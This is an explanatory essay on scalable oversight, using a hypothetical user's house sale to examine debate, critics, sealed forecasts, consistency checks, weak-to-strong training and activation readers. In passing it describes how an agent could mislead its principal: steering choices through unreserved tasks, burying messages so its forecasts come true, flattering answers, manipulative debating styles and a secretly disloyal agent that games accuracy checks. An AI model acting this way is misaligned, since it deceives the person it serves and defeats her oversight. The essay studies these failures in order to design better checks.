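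Reserving the choice doesn't stop the agent from influencing it through matters Mara hasn't reserved. The agent may be free to choose which repairs to pay for, when to renew the insurance and which of her brother's messages to put at the top of her inbox. It could handle each sensibly and still leave her with a house she has no practical choice but to sell. A more capable agent would have more ways to influence the choice, including some that Mara never thought to put on her list.

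## Debate and critique with the principal as judge

In debate and critique, two methods from scalable oversight, another AI system would challenge the agent's account on Mara's behalf. She would then only have to judge an argument, and researchers are relying on this being much easier than producing one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the idea from the theory of computation, where it is easier to verify a solution than to find one. For example, someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute.

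Unlike a completed grid, which contains everything needed to check it, the agent's account rests on years of messages and perhaps thousands of small inferences. Mara has until Friday to check it, and debate is meant to find the one inference worth her time.

### How Mara would use a debate or a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). For the sale of the house, it would go like this:

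1. Mara's agent gives its account, that she would want to sell, with its reasons.
2. A second agent, with the same access to her papers and messages, gives the opposite account, that she would want to keep the house.
3. They make claims in turn. Each may attack whichever step in the other's case it thinks weakest.
4. The side under attack defends that step with smaller claims, and the attack moves to one of those.
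5. When they reach a claim small enough for Mara to check, she checks it, and the side that was right about it wins.

Suppose the agent claims that Mara can't afford the house unless she stays in her job, and the opponent disputes its $60,000 estimate for the roof. The agent says both slopes need replacing, and the opponent answers that the surveyor condemned only the north slope. The agent says the surveyor gave the south slope two years, and the opponent says twelve. Mara opens the survey and reads "twelve", which settles the dispute without her needing to know anything about roofing or think about her father.

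Debate can greatly reduce how much Mara has to check. If an account rests on five claims, each of those on five more, and so on for four levels, there are 625 claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down, so Mara checks only one of them. The agent doesn't know which path its opponent will take, so it has a reason to ensure that every claim is sound. The opponent has a reason to look for a real flaw, because it loses if it attacks a sound claim.

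A simpler option is a single *critic*, which reads the account and lists the flaws it finds, each with a pointer to the evidence. It might tell Mara that the $60,000 includes a slope the surveyor passed, that most of the messages calling the house a duty date from the month the tax bill arrived, and that the account leaves out the option of renting. She can then check as many of these as she likes. A critic can also report that it found no flaws, and if the critic is good, that is some evidence that the account is sound. A debater has to oppose the account, so Mara will hear a case for keeping the house even if the account is perfect, and the existence of that case is not evidence that the account is wrong.

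### What the theory assumes

The original argument for debate comes from a result about computation by Irving and colleagues, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates. Suppose a judge can settle only questions that take *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If two debaters argue in front of this judge for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can certify the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

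Chess shows why debate works. To prove that White can force a win, someone would have to consider every reply Black could make, then every reply to White's answer, and so on. But if two perfect players play one game, a spectator who knows only what checkmate looks like can see who won without doing that search, because the players have already chosen the best moves.

The result assumes that the debaters play optimally, that the judge makes no mistake about the last small point, and that the question had an answer before the debate began. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise any system that solves such problems, and argues that the theory should pay more attention to how systems learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that the 2018 framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential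 number of steps, which no real debater could do. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

Mara can nearly meet the assumption about small points when the point is a number in a survey. The assumption that the answer already exists is harder to meet, because what she would want may depend on the order in which she considers things.

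### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also assumes that an opponent who knows a conclusion is false can find the false step, which isn't always true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a debater splits its case into claims, only one of them wrong, and neither side can feasibly identify the wrong one.

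Its example, which it credits to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes, is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a debater says that 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. These ranges are enough because any number that isn't prime has a divisor no bigger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The last claim is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97, and anyone can find this by trying the numbers in that range. For a number several hundred digits long, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing a divisor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. The opponent then knows that the conclusion is false but not which claim to attack. If one claim in a hundred is false and the opponent has to pick one, it will pick a true one 99 times in 100 and lose.

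The judge can't settle the debate by siding with an opponent who says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any long argument, including a correct one.

In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* still splits its case into smaller claims, but the opponent, now the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to pick one to attack. If one claim in a hundred is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can honestly give each 99%. Those estimates allow for one error in the hundred, which is enough to undermine a conclusion that needs every claim to be true. The prover can gain only by showing that an estimate is inaccurate, and it can't do that reliably if it doesn't know where the error is either.

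The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She noted that Brown-Cohen and Irving had said the same.

Mara's case may be worse than the example with primes, where there is at least a false step to find. Suppose the agent has interpreted 400 of her messages and made each one sound slightly more resentful than she meant. She might accept any one of these readings on its own. The opponent could check them all without finding a false claim, because the error is spread thinly across them. The opponent would do better to ask her whether the whole set or a different reading of the messages fits her better, but she would then no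 longer be judging a small point.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Mara is in roughly this situation when her agent explains its own account to her.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Stronger consultants, which argued for an answer unopposed, made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They found smaller gains over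 consultancy, and when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says that most of the favourable findings come from experiments that deny the judge the source text, which it calls an artificial barrier. Mara faces a real barrier, because she can't reread ten years of messages by Friday. A debater who finds the three messages that matter would help her much as Khan's debaters helped their judges. But she also has evidence that the debaters lack, such as what she felt in the kitchen last spring, and these experiments don't test that situation.

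Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the case where the judge can see everything. One model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

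In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate. If that holds for people, Mara could skip the rebuttals and spend her evening checking the critic's list.

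It is harder to measure how well debate works as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated models on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger side should win about ten direct contests out of eleven. They had models of many strengths debate and judge questions from the TruthfulQA question set, and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role. They used these lines to estimate how often *nested* oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. For debate, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, and lower rates at larger gaps.

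The estimated success rate for debate is 51.7%, which is 1.7 points better than tossing a coin, and nobody ran the whole chain to check it. The estimates for the other three contests in the study were much lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those, whereas a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time.

More encouragingly, they found that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, presumably because each faced an equally strong opponent. If this continued to hold, a more capable agent would be no better at misleading Mara in a fair debate, though she wouldn't improve with each new model as an AI judge does. Nesting would help her less, because it would put AI judges between her and the agent, and one of them would end up deciding what she would want.

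### Experiments with people

Real judges come to a debate with beliefs, including some about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, which is what Mara would reasonably think of her agent. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, talked to the model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

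Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they were more often right on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result matters most to Mara because she wants a safeguard for when the agent is wrong. In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Those who also had the model's suggestions for checking its answer did no better (73% against 74%), and both groups grew more confident in the model's answers even when these were wrong. Some people caught the models' mistakes by noticing contradictions, but these models were several generations old, and newer ones would probably contradict themselves less.

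The best recent result for debate with human judges comes from a larger experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who saw the debate, but didn't change significantly among those who heard a single adviser instead (51.3% to 48.8%).

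Debate corrected some people's mistakes, but the judges still got more than 40% of the two-choice questions wrong. On the measure used earlier for a hearing, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time whichever side is correct scores D = 0.576 − 0.424, or about 0.15, which is below the 0.25 assumed for an argument across a wide gap. If the sale is scored as before, the agent is right 95% of the time, and a debate this accurate decides Mara's objections, the average value is about 5.60, compared with 5.65 for an immediate veto. She knows more about her house than those judges knew about their topics, so she might do better, but the experiment gives her no reason to give up her veto for a debate.

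Delivery could also sway the judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length, fallacious reasoning or repeated stress on an early claim. Across 369 judges, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show an effect for any one style. The researchers also used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run, so an average debate may be less misleading.

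Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Of those, 48% still chose it, compared with 63% of the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence helps, because better judges may prefer it anyway, but it suggests an easy habit for Mara, which is to ask which document or message she could open to check each speech.

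### Debates about values

All these questions had right answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 145 questions without right answers, including moral dilemmas in which keeping a promise means breaking the law. They first asked each model every question repeatedly and recorded which side it took. Then they described a judge who leaned the other way and let the model choose a side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

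The judge was another AI model, instructed to be objective, and it usually reached the same verdict on a dilemma whoever argued it. In debates where both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, its verdicts matched 84.5% of the time. The researchers think this suggests that its prior views mattered a great deal. That would be a fault in an ordinary dispute, but it is less clearly one in Mara's, because her existing leanings are part of what the dispute is about. If she chose "keep" whoever argued for it, the reason could be that she wasn't listening or that she already knew what she wanted.

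Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, but only if the debaters' beliefs are true, because a model that sincerely misunderstands Mara would have the same advantage.

### When Mara is also the subject

Developers train and test debaters on questions whose answers they know, so that they can tell whether the better case wins. They have no such answers for a debate about Mara's wishes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that many tasks are inherently subjective or fuzzy, so a person must verify the results. That is a good reason to have a human judge, but it gives nobody a way to find out when Mara is wrong. If developers rewarded debaters for winning her verdicts, they would reward anything that sways her, including flattery.

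Testing the critic first is a partial remedy for the factual parts of an account. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before anyone relies on a critic, whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. Mara could do this with surveys and tax bills that contain planted errors. She would then be assuming that a critic good at finding mistakes about roofs is also good at finding mistakes about her. Elasky and colleagues say their own result still has to be tested on less verifiable questions.

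Another problem is that Mara, as both principal and judge, has a stake in the verdict, which a judge shouldn't have. She can't help caring whether it makes her look sentimental or disloyal to her parents, and the debaters can appeal to that. Designers of debates can usually limit such appeals by telling the debaters nothing about the judge. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, for example, debaters never learned what the judges believed. But Mara's debaters have to know about her to argue about what she would want.

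Other people can do some of this judging for Mara. In the 2026 experiment, groups that watched the debate and then voted improved from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussing it afterwards added nothing. She could ask her brother and two friends to judge the claims about money and the roof separately, and then count their votes. If they also voted on whether the house matters more to her than leaving her job, they would be deciding for her. There is no known way for her to stop judging that question and still have the answer be her own.

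The debate may also change the wish it is supposed to reveal. In the detective stories, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The culprit was the same in either order. But if Mara concludes "sell" after the agent speaks first, and would have concluded "keep" had its opponent spoken first, neither conclusion is necessarily a mistake, as when she reflects alone. She can't find out whether the order mattered, because she can't forget the debate and hear it again. If both agents write each speech before seeing the other's, neither has the advantage of knowing what the other said, but she still has to read one speech first.

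A debate can change what she wants without distorting it. If it makes her think about something new, such as what the roof money would buy, she can act on the decision she reaches. But that decision wouldn't show that the agent had been right about what she wanted before the debate.

Finally, two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake. If the model treats attachment to a parent's house as a passing symptom of grief, the opponent will argue for keeping the house without questioning that assumption. Its argument may also be less persuasive, as in the 2025 experiment, because the model doesn't believe the position it has to defend. The debate would then favour the shared mistake while appearing balanced.

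For the same reason, a critic's silence is weaker evidence. Suppose 20% of accounts like this one are wrong, and a critic finds the flaw in 90% of wrong accounts and never faults a right one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the account is wrong falls to 2.4%. Now suppose the critic has the same blind spot as the agent in 40% of wrong accounts, and finds the flaw in 90% of the rest. If it finds nothing, the chance that the account is wrong is still about 10%. Running the same critic fifty times wouldn't bring that below 9%.

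The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers, and it partly works. In the 2026 experiment, panels of seven AI judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model slipped slightly. But different models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for how much a vote can help:

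variance of the panel's error = (1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

A panel of three judges whose errors are uncorrelated has a third of the variance of a single judge. If the correlation is 0.8, the panel still has 87% of that variance. The best panel of three in the study mixed models from two developers, yet it was only slightly more accurate than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%).

Debaters from different developers would also read the same messages, so they would miss anything Mara never wrote down. She is the one most likely to notice such a gap, but she can't point it out if the rules only let her choose a winner. Elasky and colleagues report that letting judges ask questions between speeches made no significant difference in a preliminary test, but those judges knew nothing that the debaters didn't. Mara should be able to add a claim, such as that she promised to let a joiner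 use the workshop, and make both sides respond to it.

### Which claims a debate can settle

The agent's account makes claims about the world, forecasts of Mara's reactions, interpretations of what she values and an assumption about what counts as reflecting. Debate and critique help less with each of these than with the one before:

| Part of the account | What a debate or critic can do | What it can't do |
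|---|---|---|
| "The roof will cost $60,000" | Lead Mara to a document she can check | Correct an error in the document |
| "You would feel relieved six months after a sale" | Expose weak evidence, such as a comparison with people unlike her | Show whether the forecast is true |
| "The house is a duty to you, not a pleasure" | Find messages that don't fit, and offer another reading | Decide between readings that fit equally well, or weigh things she has never weighed |
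| "This is what you would want if you reflected" | Reveal that the answer depends on where she starts | Choose where she should start |

The method works much as its designers intended for claims about the world. An AI opponent that has read everything can find the wrong slope in the survey, which Mara would probably have missed, and she can confirm the error without trusting either side. The same process will also show her that some of her own objections are mistaken.

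A forecast backed by bad reasons can lose a debate and still come true. Mara would learn more from the agent's record of past forecasts than from debating this one.

Debate can reduce some interpretations of the principal to a point she can check, but not others. If the agent says she never speaks of the house with pleasure, one message about enjoying an afternoon in the workshop refutes it. A debate may also narrow to what she meant by a word, which she is well placed to answer. But if both sides agree on what every message says and still disagree about whether her attachment is grief or something she values, there is no smaller point for her to check, and she has to make up her own mind.

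The debate format can mislead when the dispute is about what should count as reflecting. One agent argues that Mara would want to sell the house, and the other that she would want to keep it. If she could end up wanting either, depending on where she started reflecting, neither agent has any reason to tell her so. A critic can tell her, because it doesn't have to defend the opposite of the answer it criticizes.

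This favours starting with a critic, preferably one built on a different model from Mara's agent, and saving debate for factual points on which the critic and the agent disagree. It also limits what a verdict should authorise. If Mara hears both sides and finds that the agent was right about the roof, the agent can correct its figures and ask her again about the sale, but it shouldn't treat her finding as permission to accept the offer.

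## Checks that do not depend on winning an argument

Debate and critique require Mara to judge arguments, and her agent is better at arguments than she is. Other tests are less demanding. For example, someone who knows nothing about wine can cover the labels and count how often an expert correctly tells two vineyards' wines apart, without having to understand what he says about the soil.

### Sealed forecasts

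At the start of each month, the agent could predict twenty decisions Mara will make that month, such as whether to renew her gym membership or lend her brother money. It would give the list to a friend of hers, who would keep it until the end of the month, when Mara would compare it with what she decided. This would give her a score that she could check without knowing how the agent made its forecasts.

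The seal stops the forecasts from influencing Mara, but the agent still knows what it predicted, and it also runs her inbox. If it has forecast that she will skip a cousin's wedding, it can make that more likely by leaving the invitation where she won't notice it. A separate copy of the agent that has no other dealings with her should therefore make the forecasts and keep them from the copy that works for her. Her friend should choose the questions, because an agent that chose its own could get a perfect score by picking easy ones, such as whether she will drink coffee.

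Suppose every forecast comes true. If the agent's real accuracy is p, the chance of n correct forecasts in a row is pⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, an agent that is right 95% of the time or less would manage 59 in a row less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would say that such a run supports an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To support 99%, Mara needs 299 in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, sets out the general method, which also allows for mistakes. At 95% confidence it gives these numbers of forecasts:

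| Accuracy to support | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Given the scores used earlier, the agent should sell despite Mara's objection only if it was justifiably more than about 96.4% sure before she objected. Supporting that figure would take 82 correct forecasts in a row.

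Even if the agent predicts every decision correctly, that may be weak evidence about whom to believe when it and Mara disagree, because Mara could have predicted most of her own decisions too. She should seal her own forecasts alongside the agent's and look at the ones that differ, since the ones they agree on don't help to decide between them. Suppose they answer 200 yes-or-no questions, differ on 20, and the agent is right about 15 of those. If they were equally good forecasters, the agent would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time.

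Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a language model's predictions against people's own judgements. Thirty people talked to the model about how an AI agent should behave. Twenty-one discussed what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple apple-picking game, and nine discussed whom a driverless car should spare. The model then predicted each person's verdicts on 50 scenarios. It was 9% to 12% more accurate when the conversation had prompted people to reflect on their reasons.

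The model was GPT-3.5, so its accuracy can't be used to estimate a current agent's. But the study does show how few judgements one person can supply in a sitting. Even a perfect score on 50 scenarios would support a claim of only about 94% accuracy. People also gave their verdicts soon after the conversation, so the model was partly predicting views it had just helped them form.

### Why a long record may not cover the house

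Collins's method assumes identical, independent trials, and Mara's decisions are neither. Suppose the agent has made 299 correct forecasts, 298 about groceries, trains and films, and one about whether she would give away her father's car. The record supports an accuracy of 99% for that mixture of decisions. For decisions like the sale of the house, the agent has one success in one attempt, which supports an accuracy of at least 5%.

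If Mara made five decisions a year as important as the one about the car, she would need almost twelve years to collect 59 of them and almost sixty to collect 299. Her agent's developer would replace the model many times before then, and each new version might predict her differently. An agent that secretly served someone else could also be accurate about groceries, because it would gain nothing by cheating there.

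She can make the record more relevant by choosing trials that resemble the sale but that she can undo. She could put her father's tools in storage for three months, or rent out the house for the summer, and have the agent forecast how she will feel afterwards. She would learn more about the house from ten of these forecasts than from a hundred about train seats, though the trials still wouldn't reproduce losing it for good.

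### Breaking the question into parts

If Mara can't judge the whole account, she may be able to judge its parts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* mentions two 2018 proposals for this, iterated amplification by Christiano and colleagues and recursive reward modelling by Leike and colleagues. Both divide a hard evaluation problem into simpler ones that people can supervise, then recombine the answers. Decomposition requires someone to answer every part, whereas a debate follows one disputed path through the account.

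For the sale, the parts might include these:

- When Mara called the house a duty in March, was she complaining?
- If somebody covered her rent for two years, would she hand in her notice?
- Would she mind if the buyer pulled down the workshop?
- Would she still mind a year later?

Separate assistants could collect the facts for each question without knowing which answer favours a sale. Mara would answer the questions that only she can answer, and a rule would combine all the answers to give "sell" or "keep".

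Small errors add up in this process. If an account has ten parts, and Mara and her assistants get each one right 98% of the time, they will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. The parts can also interact. Mara might accept losing the kitchen if she could keep the workshop, and losing the workshop if she could keep the garden, but that doesn't mean she would give up all three. And whoever lists the parts can leave one out, such as her promise to the joiner.

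Breaking the agent's account into smaller questions helps most when the account is hard to judge because of its length. It helps much less when Mara hasn't made up her mind, because some of the smaller questions are as hard as the original one. "Does the workshop matter more to you than leaving your job?" is a short question, but she has to do the same weighing to answer it.

She can at least prevent the agent from choosing the weights after it has seen her answers. Before she starts, she could write down that she won't sell if she expects to mind about the workshop a year from now. She should also answer the whole question separately. If her answers to the parts favour selling but her overall answer is "keep", she may have made a mistake, or the list may have missed something.

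### Asking the same thing twice

People can check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other even when nobody can tell whether the answers are right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a serious crime to his record.

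Mara could put differently worded questions to fresh copies of her agent that can't see each other's answers. She might ask one how likely she is to want to sell on reflection, and another how likely she is to want to keep the house. If the answers are 90% and 40%, they add up to 130%, so at least one is wrong by 15 points or more. She could also change the buyer's name, which shouldn't matter, or raise his offer, which shouldn't make her less willing to sell. Finally, she could tell one copy that she hopes to sell and another that she hopes to keep the house. If each agrees with the hope she mentioned, the agent is telling her what she wants to hear.

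A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if Mara knows nothing about roofing or her own future, but it doesn't show which one. She also has to make sure that the two questions are the same. If one copy considers what she would want after seeing the figures first, and another considers what she would want after visiting first, "sell" and "keep" may both be correct.

Finding no contradiction proves much less, because an agent can be consistently wrong. If it always treats attachment to a parent's house as grief, it will recommend selling however she words the question. Suppose 20% of accounts are wrong, and her questions would expose a contradiction in half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. An account that passes still has an 11% chance of being wrong. If her questions would expose only one wrong account in twenty, the chance is still 19%.

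Passing may be even less informative when the agent is more capable, because it can recognise two versions of one question and work out how it would have answered the other. A developer who trained the agent to pass such tests could remove the contradictions without correcting the mistake about grief.

### Training on the judgements she is surest of

Mara might try to improve the agent as well as test it. She could train it only on judgements she feels sure of, such as her certainty that she would never read her brother's letters, and hope that it extends them correctly to questions she finds hard. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which a weak model stands in for people and a strong one for a future system that exceeds them. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes,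 and the strong model trains on those labels. Researchers then compare the strong model with a copy trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the experiment in 2023, measured success as the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how much of the gap between a weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels is closed when the student learns from the teacher's labels instead. If the teacher scores 60, the student 80 and a student with correct labels 90, the share is two thirds. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and added a training term that favored its own confident answers. On language tasks it came close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its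 teacher. But on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like the one Mara's agent faces, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Results have since improved a good deal. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that earlier work never matched training on correct labels, and nearly closes that gap by discarding labels that are probably wrong. A small network takes the weak model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. The strong model trains only on labels that the network rates as likely correct. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the strong model matched and sometimes beat a model trained on correct labels. It can then label training data for an even stronger model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also skips labels likely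 to do harm, using a classifier trained on other datasets with known answers.

This supports the idea of using only Mara's best judgements, but it doesn't help her identify them. Both filters learned to recognise good labels from examples with known answers, and nobody has such examples for her reflective wishes. The filter in *Trust Functions* also uses its teacher's internal states. Mara would have to rely on how sure she feels, and people can feel very sure of opinions they have never examined.

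She would also struggle to tell whether the training had worked. The strong model is supposed to disagree with its teacher when the teacher is wrong, so both a well-trained agent and a badly trained one would sometimes contradict her. She could learn something by listing thirty questions she can't yet answer and having the agent seal its answers until she has settled some of them herself. But correct answers wouldn't show whether the agent had learned what she values or only what she tends to say.

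### Reading what the agent has left unsaid

A model may represent information internally that it doesn't reveal in its answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) connects research on this possibility to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. A developer could train the model to report this information, using questions whose answers people can check. But the model would get full reward either for reporting the information or for working out what a person would believe and reporting that. These two behaviors differ only where people are mistaken, and nobody can grade the answers in those cases.

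The second habit would come especially easily to Mara's agent, because it specializes in predicting what she believes. When she asks whether she would regret the sale, it might give the answer she would find most convincing, even if it internally represents a different one.

Researchers have tried to read a model's *activations* (the numbers inside it as it runs) instead of relying on its output. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one language model to answer plain-English questions about the activations of another. These oracles can recover facts a model learned in training even when its input doesn't mention them. But their answers are often wrong, and their confidence is a poor guide to which ones are right. They work best in controlled settings, and simpler methods may work as well for some common tasks.

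The result can also depend on which layers the oracle reads. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), an oracle for one model had a task accuracy of 6% when it read activations halfway through the model's layers, and 41% three quarters of the way through. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, worked on oracles that read several layers at once. Training can also create blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that fine-tuned oracles may fail to read particular concepts. If an oracle found no sign that the agent represents the workshop as important to Mara, the agent might not represent it or the oracle might have missed it.

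Some tools show ordinary users part of what a model represents about them. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users how a chatbot internally represents their demographic attributes, such as age and gender, and lets them change that representation. They report that it improved transparency and users' experience of the chatbot. TalkTuner is still unusual, because only three of the eleven interfaces they compare are meant for lay users. The others are for researchers and auditors.

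Huang and colleagues also imagine a more ambitious tool, Latent Mirror, which nobody has built. In their example, a user notices that her assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror shows her that the assistant may have inferred a chronic illness from one passing mention of a symptom. She can then suppress the inference and see whether the suggestions change.

Mara could use such a tool to suppress "her attachment is grief" and ask about the house again. If the agent switched from "sell" to "keep", she would know that its account depended on that assumption. This would tell her more than the agent's own list of reasons, which might omit the assumption. It would also tell her more than finding the concept in the agent's activations, because a model can represent something without using it. But even a perfectly faithful reading would only show her what the agent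 assumes about her, and she would still need to check whether those assumptions are true.

### Whether she would understand the reading

A faithful reading could be useless to Mara if she can't understand it. The agent may sort her messages by some pattern that has no name in English, just as researchers have found concepts in chess programs that human players don't use. Huang and colleagues note that one concept can split across several features as a reading tool becomes more detailed. A complete reading might consist of thousands of unnamed quantities, which would help her no more than 4,000 messages with numerical weights.

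Somebody could translate the quantities into sentences, but the principal would then have to trust the translator. Huang and colleagues warn that a model describing activations in words may produce descriptions that the computation doesn't support. The wording can also mislead. For example, "The agent believes you resent the house" suggests a considered opinion, when the reading may reflect only a statistical association between certain messages and words for burdens.

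The study of Tempo by Sapkota and colleagues gives some idea of what makes a model of a person easy to understand, although Tempo writes its model in words and doesn't read activations. Participants used two versions to correct the goals Tempo had inferred for them. One showed each goal beside the raw screenshots behind it, and the other let them trace the goal down through activities and actions to the screenshots. Thirteen of the 14 participants found the layered version transparent enough, compared with six for the screenshots alone. The two versions showed goals from different forms of the system, so the layers may not explain all of this large difference. Mara would probably do better with "you avoid the house in winter", linked to six messages, than with only the messages or only the conclusion that she wants to sell.

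People don't always check a reading, even when they can. Several participants accepted flattering goals without looking at the evidence. One knew a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the system to suggest options. Others worked harder or blocked a messaging app because Tempo was monitoring them, so it partly modelled the people they wanted to appear to be.

Huang and colleagues report that explanations of AI decisions have often done little to reduce people's over-reliance on those decisions. Designs that make people think first have done better, as have explanations that users ask for. Mara should therefore write down why she thinks she is refusing the offer before she opens the dashboard, because if she reads the agent's explanation first, she may mistake it for her own.

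### Caution set by experience

The checks so far tell Mara something about the agent. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, restrains what the agent does, and nobody has to refute it first. Several weaker *overseers*, which could be smaller models or simple rules, score each action the agent is considering. They also score a safe default, such as leaving the house unsold. The method adds up how far the scores for an action differ from the scores for the default:

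Δ = |q₁(action) − q₁(default)| + |q₂(action) − q₂(default)| + …

The agent's own score for the action is U, and the method picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets how much changes in the overseers' scores count. Suppose the agent scores a sale 10 points above doing nothing, and the scores of three overseers move by 1, 2 and 3 points, so that Δ is 6. If λ is 1, the sale still comes out 4 points ahead of doing nothing and goes through. If λ is 2, it comes out 2 points behind and the house isn't sold. Only the size of each change counts, so an overseer that strongly favors the sale also adds to the penalty.

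Experience then adjusts λ. After each action, somebody records the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst, and the method updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The user chooses α, the error rate she will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α at 10% and η at 0.3, an action with the full loss raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions offset one with the full loss, so the error rate settles at about one in ten.

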